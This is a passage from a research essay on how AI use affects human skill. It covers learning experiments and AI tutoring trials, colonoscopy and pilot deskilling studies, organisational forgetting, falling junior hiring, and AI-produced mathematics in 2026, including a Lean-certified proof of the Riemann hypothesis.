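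In the first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. About a quarter still did in the next one, despite a stricter warning. Shen and Tamkin had to move to another recruitment platform and check screen recordings before they could trust the comparison. An employer that required a minimum amount of practice without AI would probably find its staff tempted to do the same, and they would have more at stake than participants paid a flat fee.

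The assistant was also weak by the standards of late 2026. Participants had to describe what they wanted and move the answer into their own files, whereas today's coding agents can write, run and correct a program with little help. Shen and Tamkin expected such tools to damage learning more.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) found a similar split among 55 students. Students with ChatGPT scored 89% on the coding work and those without it scored 69%, but the students without it did better on quizzes about the content, both immediately and later. Right after the session, 85% of them accurately recalled a line of their own code, compared with 48% of the ChatGPT group. Recalling a line is a crude test of understanding, but it suggests how closely the students had read the code they handed in.

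By contrast, an older paper, *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), found that beginners who had used Codex, an early OpenAI code generator, did slightly better than others in a test a week later, though the difference could have been chance. Their training alternated between writing code with the generator and modifying code by hand. The manual tasks may have kept them from falling behind by giving them some of the practice they missed by using the generator.

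### When the help is gone

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a larger experiment, published in *PNAS* in 2025, with nearly a thousand mathematics pupils at a Turkish high school. Teachers reviewed a topic, and pupils practised it and then took an exam without notes or AI. During practice, one group had only their books and notes, another had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and a third had a version that used teachers' guidance to give hints and withhold answers.

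Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the first group in practice but 17% worse in the exam. Those with the tutor did 127% better in practice and about the same in the exam. Withholding answers therefore prevented the harm, but the improvement in practice did not carry over to the exam. The pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less. Anyone who judged them by their assisted work, or by their opinion of their progress, would have missed the problem.

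Restricting access to AI does not always help students learn. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, randomly assigned 334 university students to prepare for an economics exam with a textbook alone or with restricted or unrestricted access to an AI tutor. The tutor improved learning, and the students with unrestricted access did best. They had a text to study and could earn money based on their exam results, so they had good reason to use the tutor to understand the material, whereas Bastani's pupils had exercises to finish and could get the answers from a chatbot.

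### What AI tutors did in 2026

Trials published in 2026 tested AI tutors in ordinary courses. Gains ranged from very small to substantial, measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely students' scores vary.

One of the larger gains came from a trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes at 12 schools, described in Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026). Half of the classes used Gemini, Google's AI model, in about half of their lessons for eight weeks. The teacher introduced the topic, pupils worked in pairs on a shared device, and the class then discussed what they had learned. Gemini was set to guide the pupils, and only about 2% of its messages gave a direct solution. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports that the share of questions aimed at building skill rose from 68% in the first week to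 90% in the last.

An outside company wrote and ran the tests. Scores in the Gemini classes were 0.26 standard deviations higher, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile, though the confidence interval was wide (0.03 to 0.49). Stronger pupils gained much more. The reported figures imply a gain of about 0.45 standard deviations for a pupil who started one standard deviation above average and 0.06 for a pupil who started one below.

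The trial tested a whole way of running lessons, and Google gives the teachers much of the credit. Teachers in the comparison classes had the same training but kept giving their usual lessons, so the trial cannot show how much pupils would have gained from the planning, pair work and discussion without Gemini.

Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, studied 18 Tennessee middle schools over two school years. Pupils who had fallen behind attended daily mathematics sessions, and in randomly chosen grades they practised on the Khan Academy website. These pupils could decide whether to consult its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which asks guiding questions and does not give answers. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what earlier research would predict for the same website without AI.

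The records of their conversations suggest why. Nearly every pupil tried Khanmigo, but in the second year the median pupil sent it a message on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the exercises where they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that "the issue is that most students don't use it" as a good tutor. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) found that elementary school pupils used an AI reading tutor even less. Nearly half of the children who were supposed to use it alone never did, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week. Encouragement from an adult added one to four minutes.

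*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found a larger gain than the Tennessee trial. Students were tested mainly with supervised paper exams, without AI. Classes whose instructors had designed their own ways of using AI gained 0.32 standard deviations. The confidence interval ran from 0.06 to 0.59, so the true gain could be about as small as Tennessee's.

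*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with more than 6,000 Tennessee pupils that tried to isolate what makes a tutor useful. The experiment randomly varied whether practice software included AI help and whether pupils had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. Pupils with AI worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions. Those who had both AI and the three-in-a-row rule showed the most promising gain on a test a week later, but it was only marginally significant and was mostly on material they had practised. The rule alone did not improve scores.

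AI can also affect learning by changing what teachers do. FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds* describes a randomised trial that gave teachers an AI assistant. Their students felt less motivated, and students whose teachers had been weaker before the trial also scored lower in standardised final exams. This matters for mediated transmission because the harm fell on students, who had not been given the tool. A senior engineer who used AI to prepare explanations for juniors might have the same effect on them, though schoolteachers are only a rough guide to how engineers would fare.

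*StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, an American graduate school entrance test, to AI tutors, human tutors or no tutor. It found the gains from AI and human tutoring equivalent, defined as a difference of less than a quarter of a standard deviation. So AI might help to teach later generations, at least where a good test of the skill already exists.

People can also change the work instead of the tool. In the university probability course described in *What's Old Is New* (2026), some students still handed in written homework, but their mark for that part of the course came from their performance in small tutorials. Judging by exams that both groups took, they learned more than students who had graded homework and optional classes. Part of the advantage may come from extra time in class, because the other group could skip its classes, but it is also hard to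 get through a tutorial with answers copied from elsewhere.

### From an hour to a career

Random assignment makes groups alike on average, so a later difference in their scores is probably due to what the researchers changed. Shen and Tamkin can therefore conclude that access to the assistant reduced learning in their experiment. A survey finding that heavy AI users know less could not show whether they already knew less before they began using AI heavily. The experiment's conclusion applies to the whole package that people received, including the particular tool, instructions and method of payment.

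Counting participants can also exaggerate how much evidence there is. People in the same chain influence one another, as do pupils in the same class, so the wheel experiment without theories provides closer to 14 independent observations than 70, and the trial in Sierra Leone closer to 48 than 1,763.

Generalising from any of these results to a whole profession is much harder. The participants were mostly beginners in the task, and experts may know different kinds of things. *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* (Rousse and Scapini, 2026) uses a well-known but disputed model in which novices follow explicit rules and experts recognise at once that something is wrong. A new nurse works through a checklist, while an experienced one may notice that a patient is getting worse before the monitors show it. A quiz after an hour with a new library measures only the early stages of learning. The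 weapon designers MacKenzie and Spinardi studied needed five to ten years to acquire their judgement. That kind of judgement might suffer more from AI than early learning does, or less, and none of these trials lasted long enough to find out.

The experiments also don't show what happens to people who are already skilled. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* treats Shen and Tamkin's result as evidence about how skill forms, not about how fast an existing ability to check work declines. Studies of experienced doctors are more relevant to how existing skills change.

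Over decades, professions could revise their training once they noticed a problem, as the university did with its tutorials, and people might learn to use AI in ways that taught them more. Employers could also cut junior posts, so fewer people would reach the stage these trials examine. An experiment that gives every participant a place and pays them to attend cannot detect that loss.

In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, people with AI scored about 77% as high as people without it (50 divided by 65). This result doesn't support a forecast of how much knowledge would survive across generations, because the participants learned from a tutorial and none of them went on to teach anyone. Multiplying the figure over five generations, which would leave the fifth with 27% of the original knowledge, assumes that each generation learns 77% of what its teachers knew.

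A better test would combine the two kinds of experiment. Researchers could give some chains an AI assistant and others none, let each person teach the next face to face, and test everyone's ability to find planted errors without help. They could also vary whether people had several teachers and whether their pay depended on understanding as well as results. This would still reveal little about what happens over a career, but it would show whether the loss grows when the teachers also learned with AI.

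## Measurements of skill in working life

Studies of doctors, pilots and shipbuilders at work cover people who already had the skill, unlike most of the experiments with students and programmers. But employers seldom decide at random who uses a machine or when, so other changes in the same workplace can look like a loss of skill.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later, so the rate is a widely accepted measure of skill. AI systems help by marking suspected growths on the screen.

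Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021 as part of a trial. The date of an examination determined whether AI was used, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 unaided ones from the three months after, excluding each centre's first 100 examinations after the change. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience. Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed the result.

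Besides starting to use AI, the centres became busier. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let them take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that the doctors may have been tired or hurried as a result. He also doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought the doctors might only have changed their habits.

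The patients may have differed too. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, and doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over but only 15% of younger ones. The statistical adjustment only separated patients under 60 from those 60 or over, so it could have missed finer differences in age. But the later group included more men, which should have raised detection.

On days with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was better than their unaided rate in the same months but no better than their rate before AI arrived. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have begun to look less carefully with or without AI, which then made up only part of the difference.

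The fall also varied greatly between centres, as these rates calculated from the study's counts show.

| Centre | Before AI | Unaided, after AI arrived | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12 |
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −1 |

Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one. This could explain why the best centres fell furthest, but by itself it should also have made the weaker centres improve, and they got slightly worse. Much of the overall drop came from five female doctors, whose rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance.

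In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpreted its result as "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise less of what the tool does well and put their attention elsewhere. They thought this became unsafe only if hospitals failed to preserve the skills doctors need when working without AI, and they recommended regular practice with the tool switched off. Budzyń and two colleagues replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses and that trials would have to establish whether the effect was real.

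### What later colonoscopy studies found

The closest thing to such a trial so far is a Norwegian study by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian team measured the share of examinations that found a polyp at least 5 mm across, whether or not it was an adenoma.

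| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Less experienced doctors did better with AI, and neither group did significantly worse after it was removed. Among experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp once the AI was removed were 0.93 times the odds at the start (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate was 0.69, so a fall that large looks unlikely in Norway, although the two measures differ.

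The result is less reassuring for the junior doctors. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. That phase took place on average about two years into the study, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. The experienced doctors gained nothing from AI, and people who barely rely on a tool are unlikely to lose skill by using it.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they did unaided examinations, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The fall in Poland might therefore reflect a temporary habit of waiting for the AI's cue. An experiment they cite found that doctors' eyes moved over less of the picture when the AI was on. Even a temporary habit would matter if doctors suddenly lost the AI, because they would still have the habit then.

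A longer study in Japan also found no decline. Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one centre for three years after it put AI in half of its examination rooms. Doctors who started with high detection rates improved even without AI, and those with low rates stayed about the same. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), welcomed the result but noted that the study team included developers of the system. The doctors could also have improved for other reasons over three years.

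Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, raised a different worry about the Japanese data, that the AI might have been distracting doctors with trivial growths. In groups of 2,356 patients each, doctors found 31 invasive cancers without AI and only 16 with it. Okumura's *Reply to Henry and East* answered that these cancers averaged about two centimetres across, too large for AI to make much difference, and that the groups probably differed in some unmeasured way. That is plausible, but it also makes the study less reassuring, because sicker patients in the rooms without AI would make unaided detection look better than it was.

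Reviewers have reached no firm conclusion on deskilling, and *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026) calls the evidence inconsistent. There is better evidence that AI helps while it is running. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports an American study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in which detection rose among doctors of every skill level. If so, doctors who practice with the AI off will miss some adenomas that they would have found with it.

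### Flying without the automation

Aviation has studied the problem for much longer. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Designers automate whatever they can and leave people to take over when something unusual happens. Taking over requires more skill than routine work, but automation has removed the routine work that kept people skilled. Bainbridge also observed that the people supervising automated plants in her day had usually once run them by hand, and warned that later generations would not have that experience.

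The rules on how long a pilot may go without flying rest partly on a 1971 study by Mengelkoch and colleagues. They trained people to fly by instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The trainees' hand and eye skills had lasted well, but their mental skills, such as remembering procedures and keeping track of the aircraft's position, had deteriorated significantly.

Airline pilots fly regularly but leave much of the work to computers. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. With the automation off, the pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well, though few practised this. Navigating without the flight computer was much harder. All 16 had learned to navigate by radio beacon, but none had kept practising. They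 could still tune the equipment, but they lost track of where they were or what came next. Three descended below the minimum altitude for the approach, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

The researchers also disabled the warning system without telling the pilots and gave them false instrument readings. Almost all the pilots remarked that something was wrong, but far fewer acted on it. When the altimeter was faulty, 12 of the 16 followed it until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, although the cockpit had working altimeters. Five pilots never checked those, and all five strayed.

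Casner and colleagues asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, so the researchers suggested that closely following the computer's work may preserve the skill. The correlation cannot establish this, since some people may be less attentive in every task. The study also had no earlier test of the same pilots, so it cannot show how much skill each had lost.

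Pilots may be poor judges of their own decline in skill. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?* describes 30 airline pilots who believed they were still highly skilled but flew five basic manoeuvres below the standard for an airline licence.

### Recent practice and total experience

Long-haul captains have a lot of experience but make few landings, so studying them helps separate the effects of experience and practice. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared 27 of them with 30 short-haul first officers at the same European airline. The airline scheduled nearly all the pilots at random, so the sample was not limited to those confident enough to volunteer. Near the end of a simulated flight, the autopilot failed and the pilots had to follow the approach path to the runway by hand.

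| | Long-haul captains | Short-haul first officers |
|---|---|---|
| Average flying hours | 15,020 | 3,374 |
| Years since flight school | 24.6 | 4.5 |
| Landings in the past 30 days | 3.4 | 16.6 |
| Strayed beyond licensing limits | 7 of 27 (26%) | 2 of 30 (7%) |

The captains were also 20 years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of practice. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) improved on it by testing 126 randomly selected pilots in four equal groups: captains and first officers from long-haul and short-haul fleets. Fleet was the strongest predictor of performance, and long-haul pilots did worse. If age or rank were responsible, long-haul first officers should have done well. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying hours, hours on the same type of aircraft or time since flight school. An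 earlier study by Ebbatson also found that flying in the previous few weeks mattered more than total career hours.

Flying hours are a poor measure of practice because pilots spend most of a long flight watching the autopilot. Old practice also counts for less because pilots forget. Suppose the value of each landing fades by 10% a month, a rate chosen only for illustration. A landing made a year ago is then worth 28% of a new one (0.9^12), and one made five years ago is worth about 0.2%. A pilot who makes 3.4 landings every month can never build up more than the equivalent of 34 new landings (3.4/0.1), however long the career. For a first officer who makes 16.6 a month, the limit is 166, nearly reached after four and a half years.

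This argument applies to skills that fade. The test measured how accurately pilots followed a path, and a captain's experience may matter more when a crew has to decide whether to divert or how to handle a sick passenger. Nobody randomly assigned pilots to long-haul flying, but the studies agree, which makes practice the most likely explanation.

In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to include more manual flying in training and ordinary flights. Three years later, according to *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA had no process for ensuring that pilots who used automation stayed proficient in manual flight, and was poorly placed to find out how often they flew manually.

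### Minimum practice rules

Some regulators already require a minimum amount of practice. In the United States, a licensed nuclear reactor operator must do the job for at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter, a little over a tenth of full-time work. Operators who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before they can resume. Every year, all licensed operators also take an operating test and practice specified emergencies as part of their training, with a simulator where necessary. An American airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and three landings in the same type of aircraft in the past 90 days.

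The evidence that these rules work is indirect. Mengelkoch's experiment showed that skills fade without practice, and the pilot studies show that people with more recent practice perform better, but neither shows what would happen if a regulator raised or lowered the minimum. Gan and Gan, who describe the rules, found no study that isolates how a change in practice affects later unaided performance, or how long retraining takes to restore it.

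The pilot data also suggest that the airline minimum is too low to maintain manual flying skills. The long-haul captains averaged 3.4 landings in 30 days, or about ten in 90 days, which is more than three times what the American rule requires. A quarter of them still strayed beyond the limits. A landing can count even if the autopilot flew most of the approach, so pilots can meet the rule without much of the practice that the captains lacked.

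The kind of practice also matters. In the 747 study, pilots whose recurrent training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings handled the false readings no better than other pilots. Casner and colleagues thought the training might cover only a few familiar failures. The reactor rules are stronger here because they combine a minimum of real work with a test and practice for rare events. Regulators could learn more by comparing operators' test results with how many shifts they had worked, though operators who work more shifts may differ in other ways. A better study would randomly assign some operators to extra practice and test all of them a year later.

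### How fast organisations forget

A factory can lose skill even when no individual forgets anything, because people leave, change jobs or stop working together. Economists estimate this loss from production records. As workers gain experience, they need fewer hours to make each ship or aircraft. If the hours rise again after output slows, the factory has probably lost some of the benefit of past experience.

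In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple applied this method to Liberty ships, the cargo ships that American yards built to a standard design during the Second World War. They estimated that a yard lost about 25% of its production knowledge each month unless new work replaced it. They found no evidence that labour turnover accounted for the loss. In 2007 Peter Thompson re-examined the Liberty ships with better data and put the monthly loss at about 4% to 6%.

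In a 2000 study of the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar, a wide-bodied airliner, Lanier Benkard found a similar figure of about 4%. Lockheed built 250 of them from around 1970 to the early 1980s. A simple learning curve predicts that each aircraft will take fewer hours to build than the last, but when Lockheed cut production in the 1970s, the hours per aircraft went up. Layoffs are a likely reason, since they removed experienced workers and moved others into unfamiliar jobs.

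The table shows what these rates would mean if production stopped for a year. The last column uses an illustrative figure, a 20% cut in the hours needed each time experience doubles, rather than each study's own estimate.

| Estimate | Loss per month | Knowledge left after a year | Hours needed on restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships (Argote and colleagues) | 25% | 3% (0.75^12) | 3 times as many |
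| Liberty ships (Thompson, middle of range) | 5% | 54% (0.95^12) | 22% more |
| L-1011 (Benkard) | 4% | 61% (0.96^12) | 17% more |

The two estimates differ even though they cover the same ships, so neither should be used as a general rate of forgetting. Economists infer "knowledge" here from working hours, which late deliveries or design changes can also affect. The yards did not stop for a year, so the table extends the estimates beyond the data. It also leaves out records and surviving products. At a loss of 4% a month, less than 1% of the knowledge would remain after ten years, yet the Y-12 plant made Fogbank again after a longer gap with the help of old documents and samples.

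Argote and colleagues also found that yards which opened later were more productive from the start, apparently because they had learned from earlier yards. Once open, a yard no longer seemed to benefit from what other yards were learning. These findings support using existing institutions to start new ones, as in the earlier calculation of how long a group of institutions might last. They give less reason to expect established institutions to keep each other's skills up to date just because they do the same work.

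### Fewer jobs for beginners

Practice floors cannot help a profession that stops recruiting. The most discussed evidence on this is "Canaries in the Coal Mine?", published in August 2025 by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University. They used monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, and ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do. After generative AI came into wide use in late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20% lower in July 2025 than at its peak in late 2022.

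The timing has other possible explanations. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and the sharp rise in interest rates from 2022 made them cut back. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing young workers in jobs more and less exposed to AI within the same company at the same time, so that a company's general troubles would affect both groups. The decline remained, and it also appeared when they left out technology companies. It was concentrated in occupations where people mainly used AI to automate tasks, while young people's employment held up where AI mainly assisted the worker. But a company under pressure may cut its junior programmers before its junior care staff for reasons unrelated to AI, and the within-company comparison cannot exclude this possibility.

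Other data from 2025 show less change. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of AI use in 11 exposed occupations to Danish employment records and found almost no effect on earnings or hours through 2024. The Budget Lab at Yale found that the American mix of occupations was not changing much faster than it had during earlier waves of technology. These findings do not directly contradict the payroll study, because young workers are a small part of the workforce and averages can hide a fall in their hiring. Hosseini and Lichtinger, whose study Ide cites, traced the fall in junior employment at firms using generative AI mainly to slower hiring, not dismissals. There is therefore fairly good evidence that job prospects for beginners in exposed work have worsened, at least in the United States up to mid-2025, but how much of this AI caused is still disputed.

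The jobs themselves may also be changing. Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi (2026), in *Becoming The Man Without Qualities?*, examined official descriptions of American occupations from 2011 to 2025. Jobs more exposed to AI required greater proficiency in some abilities but a narrower range overall. These descriptions don't measure workers' actual skills. Still, higher requirements in a narrower range of abilities could make it harder for beginners to get a first job and to learn enough there to supervise a whole system.

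A loss of training can also go undetected in hiring figures, as it would in Ide's model. In *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, published in Communications of the ACM, the management researcher Matt Beane says that AI speeds up senior engineers but can harm juniors, who benefit from working with experts.

The effect of a fall in hiring depends on how long it lasts. In a profession where people work for 40 years and equal numbers join each year, a 13% drop in recruitment that lasts five years shrinks the profession by about 1.6% (0.13 × 5/40), while a permanent drop eventually shrinks it by 13%. In either case, a shortage of people with ten years' experience begins ten years after the first cut, and employers cannot quickly fix it by hiring more beginners.

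## Mathematics and AI research in 2026

Mathematics and AI research both changed quickly in 2026. AI systems began to solve famous open problems in mathematics, and AI companies gave a growing share of their own research to agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Mathematicians can check with near certainty much of what AI systems produce, but AI researchers have no comparable way to check the models they build.

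### 722 manuscripts and 17 million lines of code

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They covered nearly 400 families of problems, as Hadari and Koberda (2026) note in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, and most of the results came from a single prompt. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. According to the Xena Project, a blog about formal proof, about 45% came with code that a computer could check. People had to check the rest by reading the arguments. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won a Fields Medal in 2022, said the company had "annihilated my field of research" (quoted in Thompson's *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep*, 2026).

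A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859, followed six weeks later. The hypothesis says that certain zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers all lie on one line. This gives the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note on 20 November saying he had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. There was no paper, and *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports Alpöge's explanation that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A mathematician who read 20 pages every working day would need about 50 years to finish them.

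Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs in steps small enough for a computer to check. A short program called a kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its main library of mathematics, Mathlib, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). They confirmed that the library's statement of the hypothesis was correct, that the code compiled, that it proved exactly that statement, and that several independently written kernels accepted it. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same file. One of them, Andrew Sutherland of MIT, published a log, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which shows that all 175,187 modules compiled without error and that the main theorems rest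 on Lean's three standard axioms. He ran his checks with Anthropic's coding agent, but others can check the result themselves.

Certification therefore gives everyone reason to accept the theorem without trusting Alpöge, Claude or Anthropic. They need to trust only a short statement that experts have examined and a few small programs that anyone can inspect. Checking the proof was far easier than finding it, and outsiders could check it even though a company had produced it.

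According to Hadari and Koberda, certifying the proof allowed mathematicians to justify accepting the theorem. It did not enable anyone to say why the hypothesis is true. Mathematicians had hardly begun the separate work of identifying which ideas in the proof matter and where else those ideas might lead.

Even if nobody understands a Lean proof, anyone who changes a line of it can check whether it still holds. The Royal Navy, by contrast, could change its lemon juice remedy for scurvy without noticing that it had stopped working. But a teacher who doesn't understand the Lean proof cannot explain it to a student, and a researcher who doesn't understand it does not know which parts might solve another problem.

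On the day Alpöge posted his note, another mathematician circulated Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of a more general form of the hypothesis, written without AI. Within hours, according to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in it. People could follow Masullo's argument, unlike Alpöge's, but they had reason to doubt it and every reason to believe Alpöge's.

Mathematicians have feared losing a long proof before. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the basic building blocks of symmetry, took about a hundred people several decades and fills some 10,000 to 15,000 pages across hundreds of articles. As the experts aged, a small group began to write a shorter, unified version that younger people could learn. Daniel Gorenstein, who had led the work, died in 1992, before the first volume came out, and his colleagues were still publishing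 new ones three decades later. The written versions of the Riemann proof are more than 16 times as long, though much of that may be routine detail that a good exposition would leave out.

In early December the proof was two weeks old and had no human explanation yet, but it was too early to tell whether one would come. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that extracting the ideas will take years. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, which should help, because many living experts know parts of that material.

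### Four parts of mathematical work

Hadari and Koberda separate four things that a mathematical paper used to provide evidence of together.

| Their term | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Results available to mathematicians, with the arguments and evidence for them | The certified Riemann proof |
| Understanding | A grasp of how ideas depend on one another, clear enough for someone to question them | Being able to explain which step fails if an assumption changes |
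| Making sense | Fitting results and theories into the rest of mathematics, and revising both | The rethinking of geometry after the discovery of hyperbolic geometry |
| Figuring out | Finding the language and concepts that make a confused subject open to investigation | Robert Langlands's 17-page letter to André Weil, which began a research programme that continues today |

Their "knowledge" is close to what the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency calls records, and their "understanding" is close to what the agency calls knowledge.

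They build on the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who described a mathematical practice as a language, a set of accepted statements, accepted ways of reasoning, questions thought important, and shared standards. On this account, adding statements is only part of mathematical progress, which requires the whole practice to change. The October release added a great many statements but had a much less visible effect on the other parts of the practice. Hadari and Koberda repeat one criticism, "Where are the conjectures?"

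Failed attempts are also part of figuring something out, since they can show that a definition is wrong or a method cannot work. Experts often carry this information in their heads. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, according to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, so the manuscripts leave out most of the attempts.

Hadari and Koberda note that many of the manuscripts contain sophisticated explanations, that chatbots sometimes explain a paper better than its authors, and that AI may eventually do all four jobs better than anyone. But they argue that a good explanation in a manuscript no longer shows that the person who posted it understands it. Researchers in the wheel experiment could test everyone's understanding, but nobody has yet done the same for mathematicians who publish with AI.

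### A duty to later generations

Suppose that AI moves the frontier of mathematics permanently out of human reach, even for people who have AI to help them. Hadari and Koberda call this assumption the "solved axiom", and ask why anyone should go on training mathematicians if it holds. They offer several reasons, including the danger of depending on systems that nobody can question or replace. The one they consider strongest is "intergenerational epistemic stewardship", and the argument for it has six premises:

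1. Human flourishing is valuable in itself, and it includes developing and using one's powers of thought and judgement.
2. Taking part in intellectual life is an important part of flourishing, even if somebody else already knows the answer or could find it faster.
3. People alive now have a duty to preserve the conditions in which later generations can develop these abilities.
4. Institutions ought to promote flourishing, so people who want to take part in intellectual life should have a real opportunity to do so.
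5. Taking part requires something like an apprenticeship, which each generation has to provide deliberately for the next.
6. Human communities have provided it for millennia without AI and can continue to do so with or without it.

They conclude that present generations should not destroy the conditions later generations will need. This duty covers the ability to train people, but not today's journals, departments or career rewards.

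The first three premises are moral commitments, for which Hadari and Koberda cite a philosophical tradition but claim no proof. Many people would accept them, but the second is too general to settle much, because history, music and chess also exercise the mind. The argument supports keeping some serious intellectual traditions alive, but not any particular number of mathematicians. People still play, study and teach chess long after machines surpassed them, but amateurs and spectators support much of chess, whereas research mathematics depends on university salaries.

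The fourth premise protects people who want to take part, but their number could fall. In *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, Koberda (2026) worries that talented students will decide mathematics has no future. He reports that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman has stopped taking graduate students for fear of preparing them for a career that may no longer exist in recognizable form. If nobody teaches the subject, few people will discover that they like it, so low demand would be a poor reason to let it lapse.

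The fifth premise would be weaker if a later generation could learn mathematics from surviving texts with an AI tutor, because a lapse would be easier to reverse and the duty less urgent. Hadari and Koberda reply that nobody can assume AI would restore a tradition once it had disappeared. The revival at Ise gives them some support, since it relied on carpenters who had kept working elsewhere and so did not test the harder case of a complete break.

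The premises also don't fully support the conclusion. A duty not to destroy something is weaker than a duty to pay for it, yet the fifth premise implies continual effort. A university that leaves posts empty for 20 years may end a tradition without deciding to destroy it.

The argument also gives no reason to keep people skilled enough to oversee AI. The duty would still apply under the solved axiom, when nobody could follow work at the frontier. Koberda argues for oversight separately in his paper on training, where he says experts provide "epistemic redundancy" because they can question and overrule a machine's judgement. The two arguments might lead a government to fund different people. Stewardship favours giving many people the chance to do mathematics, while oversight could require a smaller group that regularly passes tests of its ability to find errors.

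### What mathematicians propose

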